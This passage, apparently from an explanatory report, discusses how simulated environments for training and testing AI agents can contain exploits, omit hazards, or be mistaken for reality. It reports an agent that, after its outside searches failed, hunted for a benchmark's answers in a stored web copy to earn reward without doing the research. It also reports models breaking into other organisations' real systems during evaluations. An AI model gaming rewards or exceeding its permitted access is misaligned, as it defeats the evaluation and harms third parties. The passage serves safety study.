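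A simulation can also contain exploits. In the September incident, the agent first tried to query outside search engines directly, but the requests failed. It then guessed that its task came from a public benchmark, found that benchmark's questions in the stored copy of the web, and searched them for the answer. The restriction kept this search away from other people's systems, but if the search had found the answer, the agent could have earned the reward without doing the research.

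A simulation can also omit hazards. An imitation email service might accept every message without simulating any effect on the recipient. Training there would not teach a policy to be cautious about sending messages, and a clean record would be weak evidence of how the policy would behave with a real account. More realistic consequences would help, but developers can simulate only the hazards they have thought of.

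An agent may also treat a real system as part of the simulation. In the evaluations where Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, the prompt had told the models that the environment was simulated and had no internet access. Anthropic suspects that when the models saw evidence to the contrary, they may have interpreted it to fit that belief. It now advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the isolation fails and the models can reach the internet.
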